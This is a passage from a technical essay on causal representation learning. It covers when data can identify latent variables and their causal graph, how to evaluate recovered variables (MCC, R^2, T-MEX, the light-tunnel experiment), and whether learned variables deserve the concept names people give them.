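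The noise terms are independent, however, and using them changes the explanation. The patient in the earlier example had inflammation of 2, kidney function of −1.5 and a risk score of $\hat z_1 - 2\hat z_2 = 5$. If both latent variables average zero, marginal values assign 2 points to inflammation and 3 to poor kidney function. But inflammation of 2 accounts for −1 of the kidney function, and only the remaining −0.5 comes from the kidneys' own noise term. In noise terms, the score is $2\varepsilon_1 - 2\varepsilon_2$, so inflammation gets 4 points and the kidneys get 1.

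One explanation makes the kidneys the main reason for the score, and the other makes it inflammation. An engineer can check the 2 and 3 by editing the latent estimates, and they hold even if the graph is wrong. The 4 and 1 are more useful to a doctor deciding what to treat, but they depend on the arrow from inflammation to kidney function and on its strength, both of which must be assumed or estimated.

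## Whether data can settle the latent variables and their graph

Rewriting the risk score in noise terms changed its explanation but not the model. During training, however, the latent variables are not yet fixed. A model that uses the noise terms as its latent variables can fit the blood panels exactly as well as one that uses inflammation and kidney function. So a good fit doesn't establish premise 1, that training recovers the latent variables and graph that generated the data.

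### Three models with the same predictions

Suppose that $Z_1$ causes $Z_2$:

$$Z_2 = Z_1 + e$$

Here $Z_1$ and $e$ are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The measurements are $x = g(Z_1, Z_2)$, and the prediction head adds the two latent variables, so $\hat y = Z_1 + Z_2$. Now use $e$ as the second latent variable instead of $Z_2$, and change the mixing function and the head to make up for it:

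$$g'(Z_1, e) = g(Z_1,\ Z_1 + e), \qquad \hat y = 2Z_1 + e$$

The new model generates the same measurements with the same probabilities as the original, and its prediction for each patient is unchanged. But $Z_1$ and $e$ are independent, so its graph has no edge. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "spurious ICA solution", after independent component analysis, a family of methods that look for independent sources.

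Rotating the independent pair gives a third model, in which $u = (Z_1 + e)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (Z_1 - e)/\sqrt2$ are also independent and normal with variance 1. Factor analysts have long known about this problem. Moran and Aragam explain that rotating normal factors does not change how well a factor analysis fits, so infinitely many sets of factors fit the same data equally well.

For a patient with $Z_1 = 1$ and $Z_2 = 3$ (so $e = 2$), the models explain a prediction of 4 as follows:

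| Latent variables | Graph | Prediction head | Points from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_1, Z_2$ | $Z_1 \to Z_2$ | $Z_1 + Z_2$ | 1 and 3 |
| $Z_1, e$ | No edge | $2Z_1 + e$ | 2 and 2 |
| $u, v$ | No edge | $(3u + v)/\sqrt2$ | 4.5 and −0.5 |

Each row could faithfully explain its own model, but the rows can't all be right about the patient. More data of the same kind would not help choose between them, because the models all make the same predictions about such data.

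Knowing that the latent variables are $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ is not enough to tell which way the arrow between them points. With normal noise, $Z_1 = 0.5\,Z_2 + e'$ describes the same distribution, where $e'$ is independent of $Z_2$ and has variance 0.5. Moran and Aragam therefore separate statistical identifiability, which concerns the latent variables, from causal identifiability, which concerns the graph, and neither implies the other.

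### The general impossibility result

The trick in the example works for any model. If $m$ is an invertible function of the latent variables, then

$$x = f(z) = f\big(m^{-1}(m(z))\big)$$

so $m(z)$ can serve as the latent variables, with $f \circ m^{-1}$ as the mixing function. To pin down $z$, researchers have to restrict the mixing function, the distribution of the latent variables, or both.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that when the mixing function is nonlinear, an algorithm cannot identify the true factors just by searching for independent ones, even if the true factors are independent. Locatello and colleagues brought the problem to a wider machine learning audience in 2019. Moran and Aragam trace both results to an old construction that uses a rotation. It transforms each independent factor to have a normal distribution, rotates the factors, and then reverses the transformation.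 The new factors are independent and have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new factor is a mixture of all the old ones.

Latent variables are easier to recover when the mixing function is linear. If the independent factors are also not normal, the data determine them up to order and scale. But this doesn't settle a causal graph. In the example with non-normal noise, the independent factors are $Z_1$ and $e$, so a method that recovers independent factors would reliably return that pair with no edge between them. Moran and Aragam cite a proof that even with linear mixing, it is impossible in general to recover the latent graph without at least one intervention on each latent variable.

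### What restores identifiability

Most theorems in the field are about recovering the latent variables up to reordering and a separate invertible rescaling of each one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that data from interventions cannot remove these ambiguities. They are mostly harmless for explanation. If training stretches the inflammation scale and the head compensates, inflammation still gets the same marginal Shapley value. But a rescaling can also reverse the scale, so that severe inflammation becomes a low number. Somebody therefore has to check the direction against the measurements before writing "inflammation is high".

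A mixture of latent variables is more serious, because points that belong to one variable then go to another. How much mixing remains depends on what extra information the researchers have:

| Extra information or assumption | What it recovers | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect interventions on every latent variable | Latent variables and graph | Order and separate rescaling |
| Imperfect interventions, with linear effects among the latent variables | Which variables lie upstream of which | Which upstream effects are direct, unless the graph is sparse |
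| A label such as the environment that each record came from | Latent variables, given conditions on how their distribution varies | A linear mixture or, under stronger conditions, order and rescaling |
| Several views of the same case | The group of latent variables that the views share | Any invertible mixing within the group |
| Time series with known interventions | Each latent variable | Separate rescaling |
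| Sparse mixing | Latent variables | Order and rescaling, and often the direction of some arrows |

**Interventions.** An intervention is perfect if it cuts a variable off from all its causes. In the example, setting $Z_2$ at random, regardless of $Z_1$, would be a perfect intervention. The true model fits the new data after a change to one equation. In the spurious model, $e = Z_2 - Z_1$ now depends on $Z_1$, so a graph with no edge no longer fits. If the intervention only adds something to $Z_2$ and leaves the influence of $Z_1$ in place, it is equivalent to an intervention on $e$ in the spurious model, and both models fit. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give this as the intuition for why imperfect interventions are generally not enough.

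For two latent variables, they prove that observational data plus one perfect intervention on each variable is enough to identify the variables and their graph, provided that the distributions are not finely tuned to one another. For more than two, their theorem needs two different perfect interventions on each variable. Moran and Aragam add that this theorem requires knowing which pairs of datasets come from interventions on the same variable. One intervention per variable is enough if the latent variables have linear effects on one another and normally distributed noise.

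These conditions are hard to meet in a hospital. A drug that improves kidney function by a fixed amount is an imperfect intervention, since inflammation still affects the kidneys. Many drugs also act on several things at once. Laboratory biology comes closer to meeting the conditions. Moran and Aragam's leading example is an experiment that switches individual genes off or on in thousands of cells.

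**Environments and views.** Records from several hospitals or periods can help if the latent variables are distributed differently in each. With a second view, such as a heart trace taken along with the blood panel, a multiview method can isolate inflammation if it is the only latent variable that affects both. If kidney function also affects both, the method may return two columns that each mix the two variables. The theorem in *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limit. It uses directly observable latent factors to help find the rest, and recovers the latent variables up to reordering and mixing within groups.

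In time-series methods, the order of events reveals some of the causal directions. CITRIS, the best-known method that uses known interventions, requires a record of which variable somebody intervened on at each step. It also assumes that no latent variable affects another within the same step. Monthly economic data would often break this assumption, since interest rates can move share prices within minutes.

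The simplest sparsity assumption is that each latent variable has at least one anchor, a measurement that depends on it and on no other latent variable. C-reactive protein could be an anchor for inflammation. Rotating the latent variables would destroy this pattern, so the assumption rules rotations out. But judging whether a measurement is an anchor requires medical knowledge.

Researchers can also use sparsity to learn about the graph without interventions. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (Ng, Dong and colleagues, 2024) searches linear models for the graph with the fewest free parameters that can reproduce the correlations among the measurements. With enough data, this finds the true graph or one equivalent to it. The set of equivalent graphs can be large, and an analysis of Hong Kong stocks left 19,008. Ng, Dong and colleagues also prove that the data cannot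 determine the variance of the latent noise terms, so researchers may as well set it to 1.

The remaining ambiguity matters more for some uses than for others. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that a suitable measure of the strength of each causal influence is the same in every equivalent solution. The number in a statement such as "kidney function falls by 0.5 for each unit of inflammation" can vary between solutions because it depends on the units.

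### Scores for recovered latent variables

Researchers can score a method only where they know the true latent variables, which usually means simulated data. The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each true variable with a learned one in the way that gives the best total, and then averages the correlations, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac1d \sum_{j=1}^{d} \big|\operatorname{corr}(z_j,\ \hat z_{\pi(j)})\big|$$

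A second score, $R^2$, is the share of a true variable's variance that the learned variables can predict. The structural Hamming distance counts the edges on which the learned graph differs from the true one.

*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) distinguishes component-wise MCC, which measures whether individual learned columns line up with individual true factors, from the $R^2$ of the whole representation, which measures how much information it retains, whether or not the columns line up. On the simulated scenes of the CausalVerse benchmark, Li, Sun and colleagues report that one training objective reached an $R^2$ of 0.92 with an MCC of 0.36, and another reached an $R^2$ of 0.69 with an MCC of 0.08. A prediction head attached to such columns could be accurate, because they retain nearly all the information, but an explanation that treated each column as one factor would be wrong.

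*Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) reports better results on rendered images with 11 factors, some of which influence the next image through noisy causal links. Its method consistently recovered most of the causal factors, but how well it did so depended on a technical choice in the training objective. The recovery was affine, so each learned column could still be a weighted sum of several factors.

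A high MCC can mislead too. Suppose a method returns the spurious pair $Z_1$ and $e$ in the three-model example. The first correlates perfectly with the true $Z_1$, and the correlation between $e$ and the true $Z_2$ is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. The MCC is therefore about 0.85, even though the solution has lost the only edge in the graph.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, criticise $R^2$ on similar grounds. If $Z_2 = aZ_1 + e$, then a column that contains $Z_1$ and nothing else predicts $Z_2$ with

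$$R^2 = \frac{a^2\operatorname{Var}(Z_1)}{a^2\operatorname{Var}(Z_1) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

With $a = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.1, this is 0.91, so judging by the score, the column would appear to have captured $Z_2$ as well. They also show that a method can get a perfect graph score even when its latent variables are still mixed together, so a graph score means little without a separate check of the variables.

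### The light tunnel

Until recently, nearly all tests of these methods used synthetic data, often generated to fit the method's own assumptions. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, describe a trade-off between realistic data and precise evaluation, because real data rarely come with known latent variables. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, avoided this trade-off by building a physical system whose hidden causes they could set.

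The system is a long box with a coloured light source at one end and a camera at the other. Between them are two polarizing filters that the experimenters can rotate. The true latent variables are the system's five inputs, which are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the filters. The outputs are the camera images and readings from light, current and angle sensors, and a method has to recover the inputs from them.

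This should be an easy case. Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the lights until the camera overexposes, and the polarizers scale it by $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$, a textbook law. A small neural network can imitate the images convincingly. In the real tunnel, though, the lights flicker and the sensors add noise, so the same inputs don't always give exactly the same outputs. Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of three families and trained each from five random starts. To see how much this randomness in the tunnel matters, they also ran each method on a noise-free simulation.

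The contrastive method, published by Buchholz and colleagues in 2023, learns by comparing ordinary data with data from interventions. It assumes linear effects among the latent variables and Gaussian noise, so Gamella and colleagues sampled the five inputs from a model that meets both assumptions. They collected 10,000 images without interventions and, for each input, another 10,000 with an intervention on that input.

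The MCC fell from 0.891 on the simulated images to 0.285 on the real ones, and the average number of errors in the graph rose from 2.0 to 7.6. The five starts also returned very different graphs on the real data. Gamella and colleagues followed the original procedure and kept as many edges as the true graph has. This gave the method an advantage it would not have in an application, where that number is unknown.

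They conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing process, perhaps because noise makes it harder to detect interventions among the latent variables, which the method has to do. That seems likely, since noise is the main difference between the two datasets. It would be a problem in medicine, where measurements are much noisier than in a sealed box.

The **multiview method** looks for the latent variables that two sets of measurements share. The images depend on all five inputs, the colour sensors depend only on the three colours, and each angle sensor depends on the angle of one polarizer. Comparing the images with the colour sensors should therefore isolate the colours, and comparing them with an angle sensor should isolate that angle.

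The method partly succeeded. It learned the colours more easily than the angles, and it consistently predicted the shared variables better than the others, though this difference was barely noticeable when it compared the images with an angle sensor. It failed to recover $\theta_2$ even though one of its inputs was a sensor reading almost perfectly correlated with $\theta_2$. Results on the simulated data were about the same, so noise was not the main problem. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the image encoder never learned the faint traces that the angles leave in the pictures, though they confirmed that the traces are there.

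Yao and colleagues' criticism of $R^2$ partly applies here because the inputs were causally related. Even a perfect estimate of the shared variables would have predicted the others to some degree, so a small difference in $R^2$ is weaker evidence of mixing than it seems. Gamella and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs were correlated, but this doesn't explain the failure to recover $\theta_2$.

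To test CITRIS, they ran the tunnel as a process over 100,000 time steps, changed a random input at most steps, and gave CITRIS the identity of the changed input. They then measured how well the learned variables assigned to each input predicted it. The average $R^2$ was 0.092 on real data and 0.120 on simulated data, where 1 would be perfect. The highest $R^2$ between an input and the variables assigned to a different input was 0.620 on real data and 0.636 on simulated data, where it should have been close to 0. The inputs in this evaluation were sampled independently, so correlation among them can't explain these wrong pairings.

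CITRIS had done well on visually complex synthetic data, and Gamella and colleagues could not explain why it failed here. The original procedure uses the true latent variables to choose among trained models, but they left out this step because no real user would have those variables. Doubling the training time and making several other changes did not help.

They acknowledge that the latent causal structure was synthetic, because a computer chose the five inputs according to a causal model that the experimenters had written. The tunnel therefore tests assumptions about how latent variables produce measurements, but not whether a structural causal model describes causes in nature well. They chose methods partly by whether the code was available, and they report that preprocessing and network design drastically affected the results, so more tuning might improve them. Success on the tunnel would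 not guarantee success elsewhere, but failure on such a simple system is a reason to expect failure on much harder ones, such as a panel of blood tests from sick patients.

Since then, nobody appears to have published a successful recovery of the latent variables on this testbed. Later papers use light tunnels for other tasks. *CDFM* (2026) describes a model pretrained on synthetic data that did well at finding the causal graph among variables the tunnel's instruments measure directly. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses the tunnel to study predictions under changed conditions. The CDFM result suggests that finding the graph is manageable once the variables are known, and that much of the difficulty lies in finding the variables.

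Researchers have also made progress on simpler latent variables. Zhang and colleagues simulated 10,000 images of balls on a seesaw and recovered the latent graph exactly. Four yes-or-no latent variables governed the images, each of which had only 256 black or white pixels.

### Repeated runs and doubtful benchmarks

The tunnel experiment found failures on simulated data as well as real data, which raises the question of how far to trust published successes. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, reran the public code of CausalVAE, an influential method from 2021, ten times on each of two synthetic datasets. They scored it by the maximal information coefficient, which measures how strongly the learned variables depend on the true ones:

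| Dataset | Original paper | All ten runs | Best five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 69.1 ± 21.7 | 81.2 ± 5.9 |
| Flow Noise | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 57.3 ± 26.6 | 74.1 ± 1.0 |

The spread across runs is more worrying than the lower averages. On Flow Noise the best five runs match the published figure, so the method can evidently work, but someone who trained it once could get a much worse result. On Pendulum even the best five runs fall below the published figure. The original paper also reports tests on photographs of faces, but its public code doesn't cover those experiments.

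Different scores can favour different methods. In a comparison of three methods on Pendulum, CausalVAE had the best maximal information coefficient but the worst image reconstruction, and an older method that assumes independent factors scored best on robustness to interventions. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed propose combining all the scores into one number, and CausalVAE comes last on it. The combined score might suit people who want to generate images, but it obscures the scores that matter for explanation, because sharp images don't show that the latent variables are the right ones.

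They also criticise the benchmarks made from real data. Many papers use a collection of celebrity photographs with causal graphs that researchers drew by hand. One of these graphs has an arrow from gender to whether the eyes are open. Another implies that age and gender are independent, but a statistical test found that they are not independent in these photographs. Earlier researchers dealt with this by discarding photographs until the data agreed with the graph. A method that recovers such a graph has matched the assumptions of whoever drew it, which may have little to do with real causes.

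### Latent variables as measurements

Yao and colleagues suggest treating a learned latent variable as a measurement of a causal variable, as a thermometer reading is a measurement of temperature, rather than as the causal variable itself. The question is then what each learned variable measures, and whether it measures anything else.

A column $\hat Z_j$ exclusively measures $Z_i$ if $Z_i$ is the only causal variable that it depends on. The other causal variables may still correlate with the column, because they are causally related to $Z_i$, but they should tell nothing more about it once all the remaining true variables are known. So for each variable $Z_i$ that a column should not measure, Yao and colleagues test whether

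$$\hat Z_j \perp Z_i \mid \text{all the other true variables}$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". They run the same test for the variable that the column should measure, and there they expect it to find dependence. Their score, T-MEX, counts the results that differ from what the researchers expected, so lower is better.

The test detects the spurious pair that had an MCC of 0.85. The column $e$ should measure $Z_2$ alone, but $e = Z_2 - Z_1$, so it still depends on $Z_1$ when $Z_2$ is known.

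In a simulation they compared a well-trained model with a copy that they had corrupted by mixing two other variables into its column. The well-trained column predicted its intended variable with an $R^2$ of 0.998, but it also predicted the other two with 0.75 and 0.80, simply because they were correlated. For the corrupted column the figures were 0.94, 0.54 and 0.66. Anyone who judged purity by low $R^2$ for the other variables would have preferred the corrupted one. T-MEX averaged 0.12 for the good model and 2.00 for the corrupted one. (A perfect model would average up to 0.10, because each test has a 5% rate of false alarms.)

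They also tried it on videos of ants, from an experiment on whether exposure to a chemical changes how much the ants groom. Here a model fails the test if its estimate of grooming still depends on the exposure once the true grooming is known. They trained 2,400 models and kept those that recognised grooming with more than 80% accuracy. Some of these still failed the test, and they gave more biased estimates of the chemical's effect than those that passed ($p = 0.0047$, though models trained on the same videos are not independent evidence).

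Yao and colleagues judge a measurement by its use. A column that captures a variable up to a nonlinear rescaling is good enough to adjust for that variable in a suitable analysis, but not to estimate a treatment's average effect on it, because the size of an effect depends on the scale. This standard is sensible for explanations too. Saying that a prediction depends on kidney function requires a column that measures only kidney function, and saying how much a treatment would improve kidney function also requires the right scale.

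The main limitation is that the test requires the true variables, at least for a sample of cases. People could watch the ants and label their grooming. A hospital could check a kidney column against a direct measurement of filtration in some patients. But the test can't be run when nobody has ever measured the latent variable, as with market sentiment.

### Stability across random starts

Anyone can check whether a method gives consistent results by training the model from several random starts on the same data, matching the latent variables across runs while allowing for differences in sign and scale, and comparing the graphs and the explanations for the same patients. The matching matters because Sadeghi and Abd Almageed found that one model's score ranged from 13% to 67% depending on which latent variable they paired with which factor.

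If an explanation cites a latent graph as a fact about the world, that graph should at least be stable across runs with different random starts. The contrastive method would have failed this test on the light tunnel's real images, and its users could have seen this without knowing the true inputs. If the runs produce different graphs, the arrows reflect the random start at least as much as the data, and only the parts the graphs share are worth reporting.

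An unstable model can still explain its own predictions faithfully, but it creates a practical problem for the institution that relies on it. A bank that retrains its model every month could give a borrower the same score each time but a different reason for it, and each reason would be true of that month's model.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that the graph is right, because every run can make the same mistake. On the simulated tunnel images, the contrastive method's graph had exactly two errors in all five runs. With linear mixing and non-normal noise, a search for independent factors would return the spurious pair $Z_1$ and $e$ from every starting point. Ruling out that pair requires an intervention on $Z_2$ or a defensible assumption about what each measurement depends on.

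## Whether a latent variable means what its name says

Even if a method recovers inflammation and kidney function perfectly, and gives the same result from every random start, its output is two unlabelled columns of numbers. Somebody has to decide which column is inflammation, and premise 2 is that the names people choose are right.

Moran and Aragam distinguish whether a factor can be interpreted at all from whether it corresponds to a concept that is meaningful to people. Identifiability and knowing which measurements depend on a factor both make it easier to interpret, but neither guarantees that it corresponds to a meaningful concept. "Meaningful" has no formal definition, and even the word "size" could refer to the size of an object, a computer file or a population. Some factors are real but of no interest in themselves, such as the batch in which a laboratory processed its samples,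 and identifiability theorems do not distinguish them from other latent variables.

### What rescaling does to a value

Consider the statement "inflammation was 2.3". Most identifiability theorems recover each latent variable only up to an invertible rescaling, so three equally good models could give these values for the same three patients:

| Patient | $z$ | $-z$ | $e^z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | −2.3 | 10.0 |
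| B | 1.2 | −1.2 | 3.3 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

A has nearly twice as much inflammation as B on the first scale and three times as much on the last. The gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C on the first scale but is three times as large on the last. On the reversed scale, A has the lowest value.

B lies between A and C on all three scales. A continuous invertible function of one variable either always rises or always falls, so it can reverse the order of the patients but can't change it in any other way. Once the direction has been checked against the blood tests, "higher than in 98% of patients" has a stable meaning. If a theorem shows that the scales can differ only by a linear rescaling, "2.3 standard deviations above average" also has a stable meaning.

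The number 2.3 is still a fact about the trained model, and an explanation that reports it can be faithful. But reading it as an amount of inflammation, or comparing it with a value from a retrained model, would be a mistake.

### Discrete latent variables

Zhang and colleagues argue that discrete latent variables give more stable interpretability because, under suitable conditions, the data determine everything about them except their order. They mainly study sets of yes-or-no variables, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a pupil has mastered a skill.

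Two such variables have four possible states. The first step of their proof does not determine which state is which, leaving $4! = 24$ possible labellings. They then require that neither variable's set of measurements contains the other's. This leaves 8 labellings, which differ only in the order of the variables and in which value of each is labelled 0. An assumption about direction rules out swapping 0 and 1, so only the two orders remain. The result holds for all but exceptional parameter values. It requires at least $2K + 1$ measurements for $K$ variables, so the hospital's four blood tests would be one too few for two latent variables.

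The assumption about direction is that a measurement's expected level is higher when all of its latent causes are present than when any is missing. Researchers therefore have to know beforehand whether each measurement rises or falls with its causes. The blood protein albumin, for example, falls during inflammation, so they would need to reverse its scale first.

Discrete variables avoid the rescaling problem, but partly by assuming that the underlying quantity has distinct states. If kidney function varies by degree, a yes-or-no variable called "kidney failure" will divide patients wherever the split best fits the measurements, which may not be where doctors would divide them. Zhang and colleagues point out that recovering a continuous variable and then choosing a cut-off is no better, because the meaning of the cut-off changes with the scale. Their use of discrete variables seems most convincing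 where experts already think in distinct states.

### When a name transfers

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) treat naming as a problem of communication between a machine and a particular person. They imagine that the person has a knob for each of their own concepts and can watch the machine's variables on a display. Turning a knob intervenes on that concept. If the person can work out which variable responds and how, they can give it the concept's name.

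They call the machine's variables aligned with the concepts if each variable $M_j$ has the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big)$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out one concept $G$ for that variable and $N_j$ is independent noise. Two conditions must hold:

- While the chosen concept stays fixed, the variable does not change, even if somebody forcibly changes all the other concepts.
- Averaged over the noise, the variable always rises or always falls as the concept increases.

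A variable that blends colour with shape fails the first condition. A variable that records low, medium and high as 2, 3 and 1 fails the second, because a person adjusting it would find the effect hard to predict.

Dialysis would be a good test of a column called kidney function because it removes creatinine and urea from the blood but doesn't repair the kidneys. If the column improves after dialysis, it measures those waste products and is misnamed.

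When a theorem recovers continuous variables up to order and separate rescaling, both conditions hold for the true causes of the data. But the variables have to align with the person's concepts, which may differ from those causes. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a ripe apple. Most people can't understand the biological processes that make it look ripe, but they easily understand "redness", which isn't one of those processes. The right concepts also depend on the audience, since an explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial" may suit a doctor but mean nothing to the patient.

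Correlation between concepts does not by itself prevent alignment. Two concepts with a common cause are correlated in the data, but intervening on one does not change the other. Alignment is harder when one concept causes another, because changing the first also changes the second. Marconato and colleagues discuss the example of a piece of metal whose temperature affects its colour.

In their successful case, the machine has separate variables for the temperature in Celsius, the temperature in Fahrenheit and the colour. Heating the metal changes all three. Changing the colour directly changes only the colour variable, and if somebody sets both temperature and colour, the colour variable matches the colour they set. A person could name all three variables correctly, and having two for temperature does no harm because both correspond to the same concept.

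The failure occurs when the machine's own causal graph has no arrow from temperature to colour. Its variables still measure the right things when somebody heats the metal, but changing the temperature variable inside the machine leaves the colour variable unchanged. A person who knows that heat changes colour would expect both to change, so alignment alone does not guarantee that the names transfer. The hospital's predictor has the same problem, because overwriting its inflammation estimate leaves its kidney estimate unchanged.

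In 2023 Marconato and colleagues knew of no suitable measure of alignment for concepts that affect one another. The T-MEX test, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2025, partly fills this gap, but it requires the true values of the concepts.

### Which actions count as interventions

The knob test assumes that people agree on what it means to turn a knob. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that this agreement is usually missing, and that without it a causal model makes no testable predictions about actions.

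In an opening dialogue, Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$, so she predicts that setting $B$ to 5 will leave $A$ unchanged. Omar does something that makes $B$ equal 5, but $A$ is now always 1. Sofia answers that he must have intervened on $A$ as well, and asks him to be more careful. When he finds an action that leaves $A$ unchanged, she says that this confirms her prediction. But she attributes any change in $A$ to an intervention on $A$, so no result could have counted against her prediction.

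The same dispute could arise over inflammation. Ibuprofen reduces inflammation but can also harm the kidneys. If patients' kidney function worsens when they take it, the model may be wrong that lowering inflammation protects the kidneys, or ibuprofen may not be an intervention on inflammation alone.

Jørgensen and colleagues use the word "interpretation" for a rule that matches real actions to interventions in a model. A model is valid under an interpretation if it correctly predicts the result of every action that the rule matches to an intervention. They consider four requirements that sound reasonable:

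- If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
- An action does not count as an intervention if it creates dependences that the graph rules out.

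They prove that, for actions that change the distribution of the variables, only Sofia's rule meets all four. Under her rule, every model that fits the ordinary data is valid, so no experiment can refute any of them.

Their cholesterol example shows how a variable's effect can depend on the action that changes it. Suppose LDL and HDL cholesterol are independent with variance 1, and the average heart disease score is $2\,\text{LDL} - \text{HDL}$. In data that record only total cholesterol, the score rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of total cholesterol. But a diet that adds one unit of LDL raises the score by 2, and a diet that adds one unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A diet that adds half a unit of each raises the score by 0.5. So whether total cholesterol has the effect in the model depends on which diets count as interventions on it.

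They therefore call a representation causal relative to an interpretation and a set of interventions if some causal model of the representation is valid under them. By this definition, there is no single true set of causal variables, and suitably rescaled latent variables can be just as causal as the originals. The definition is so permissive that even a column that always equals zero qualifies, which means researchers need further criteria to find useful variables.

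Jørgensen and colleagues accept that scientists can often rely on protocols and background knowledge to tell them what a proper experiment looks like, but they regard these as unstated interpretations and doubt that similar conventions exist for learned latent variables. One alternative is to count only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention, so that a study of smoking would exclude participants who took up exercise at the same time. This needs a measure of simplicity, and in one of their examples the same model is valid under one measure and invalid under another. Researchers could instead require that every action change only one variable. Experiments could then refute a model, but a single action that affected two variables might be enough to reject a sensible one.

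The argument doesn't make causal claims arbitrary. Once a hospital specifies which treatments count as "lowering inflammation", patients' results can show that the model is wrong. The difficulty is greater for an unnamed latent variable, since no medical protocol describes how to change column 7. It is much smaller for claims about the predictor, because there is no dispute about what overwriting a stored number changes.

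### Latent variables built from known biology

Designers can build names for latent variables into the encoder instead of assigning them after training. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (de la Fuente, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) does this for experiments that perturb individual genes in thousands of cells. Its model, SENA-discrepancy-VAE, modifies an earlier causal representation method whose latent factors were hard to relate to known biology.

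The first layer of its encoder has one unit for each biological process in a list taken from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. The activity of process $k$ is

$$\alpha_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_i W_{ik}\, M_{ik}\, x_i\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the expression of gene $i$, $W_{ik}$ is a learned weight and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The mask $M_{ik}$ is 1 if the catalogue assigns the gene to the process, and a small number $\lambda$ if it does not. Setting $\lambda = 0$ shuts out all other genes, while a positive value allows for gaps in the catalogue. The second layer takes weighted sums of the process activities to produce the noise terms of the causal factors. A user can therefore trace each factor back to a weighted list of processes, though not usually to a single one.

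The main dataset came from leukaemia cells, with 105 perturbations of single genes and 131 of pairs. de la Fuente and colleagues trained on unperturbed cells and single perturbations, then predicted gene expression under the pairs. The table gives the distance between the predicted and actual distributions, so lower is better:

| Latent factors | Original encoder | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
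|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| 70 | 1.73 | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| 35 | 1.99 | 1.95 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 2.43 | 2.50 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 2.60 | 2.90 |

The strict mask raised the error by 8% to 15%, while the loose mask kept it within 3% of the original. But the loose mask gives a weaker guarantee that variables match their names, because training can offset a mask value of 0.1 by making the weight ten times larger. In a preliminary comparison, the encoder with $\lambda = 0.1$ was only slightly sparser than an ordinary one. The causal graph that de la Fuente and colleagues interpret comes from the strict version, so the most accurate model is not the one with the clearest names. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 or 0.001 looked like a good compromise in the preliminary tests, but the main comparison did not include those values.

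The names were tested by checking whether perturbing a gene had the largest effect on the processes that contain it. On average, it did for almost all of the 37 genes that could be tested. The design partly ensures this result, since the gene's own expression feeds directly into those processes.

They also found support in the literature for some of the arrows. One arrow runs from a factor associated with hydrogen peroxide production to another associated with "endothelial cell morphogenesis", and hydrogen peroxide is known to stimulate the growth of endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. But the dataset contains leukaemia cells, not endothelial cells. The second factor's name correctly labels a set of genes in the catalogue, but a reader could easily read it as a description of what the cells were doing.

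Another difficulty is that the underlying theory assumes each perturbation targets a single latent factor. Perturbing a gene usually affects several processes, so one factor has to represent them all. Both the original model and the new one assigned more than half of the perturbations to one or two factors. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that future methods should try to drop the assumption.

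### Names from labels

A simpler remedy is to have experts label some cases with the concepts they care about. This may not take many labels if a method has already recovered the latent variables. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching $\ell$ yes-or-no concepts to a representation could take up to $2^\ell$ examples if the representation is unaligned, but roughly $\ell$ if it is aligned. For ten concepts, that is up to 1,024 examples compared with about ten.

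Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, developed a way to match learned variables to concepts without interventions. They assume that a causal representation method has recovered the variables up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, and that each concept corresponds to one variable. For each concept, they run a regression on all the learned variables, with a penalty that pushes the influence of irrelevant variables towards zero. They then choose the one-to-one matching with the largest total influence. The regression also learns the scale and direction, so "inflammation was 2.3" can be expressed in the experts' units.

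The error has a proven, explicit bound when a linear regression on chosen features of the variable can express the rescaling. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ labelled cases and grows only slowly with the number of concepts. A more flexible version handles other invertible rescalings, but its guarantee applies only as the number of labels grows without limit.

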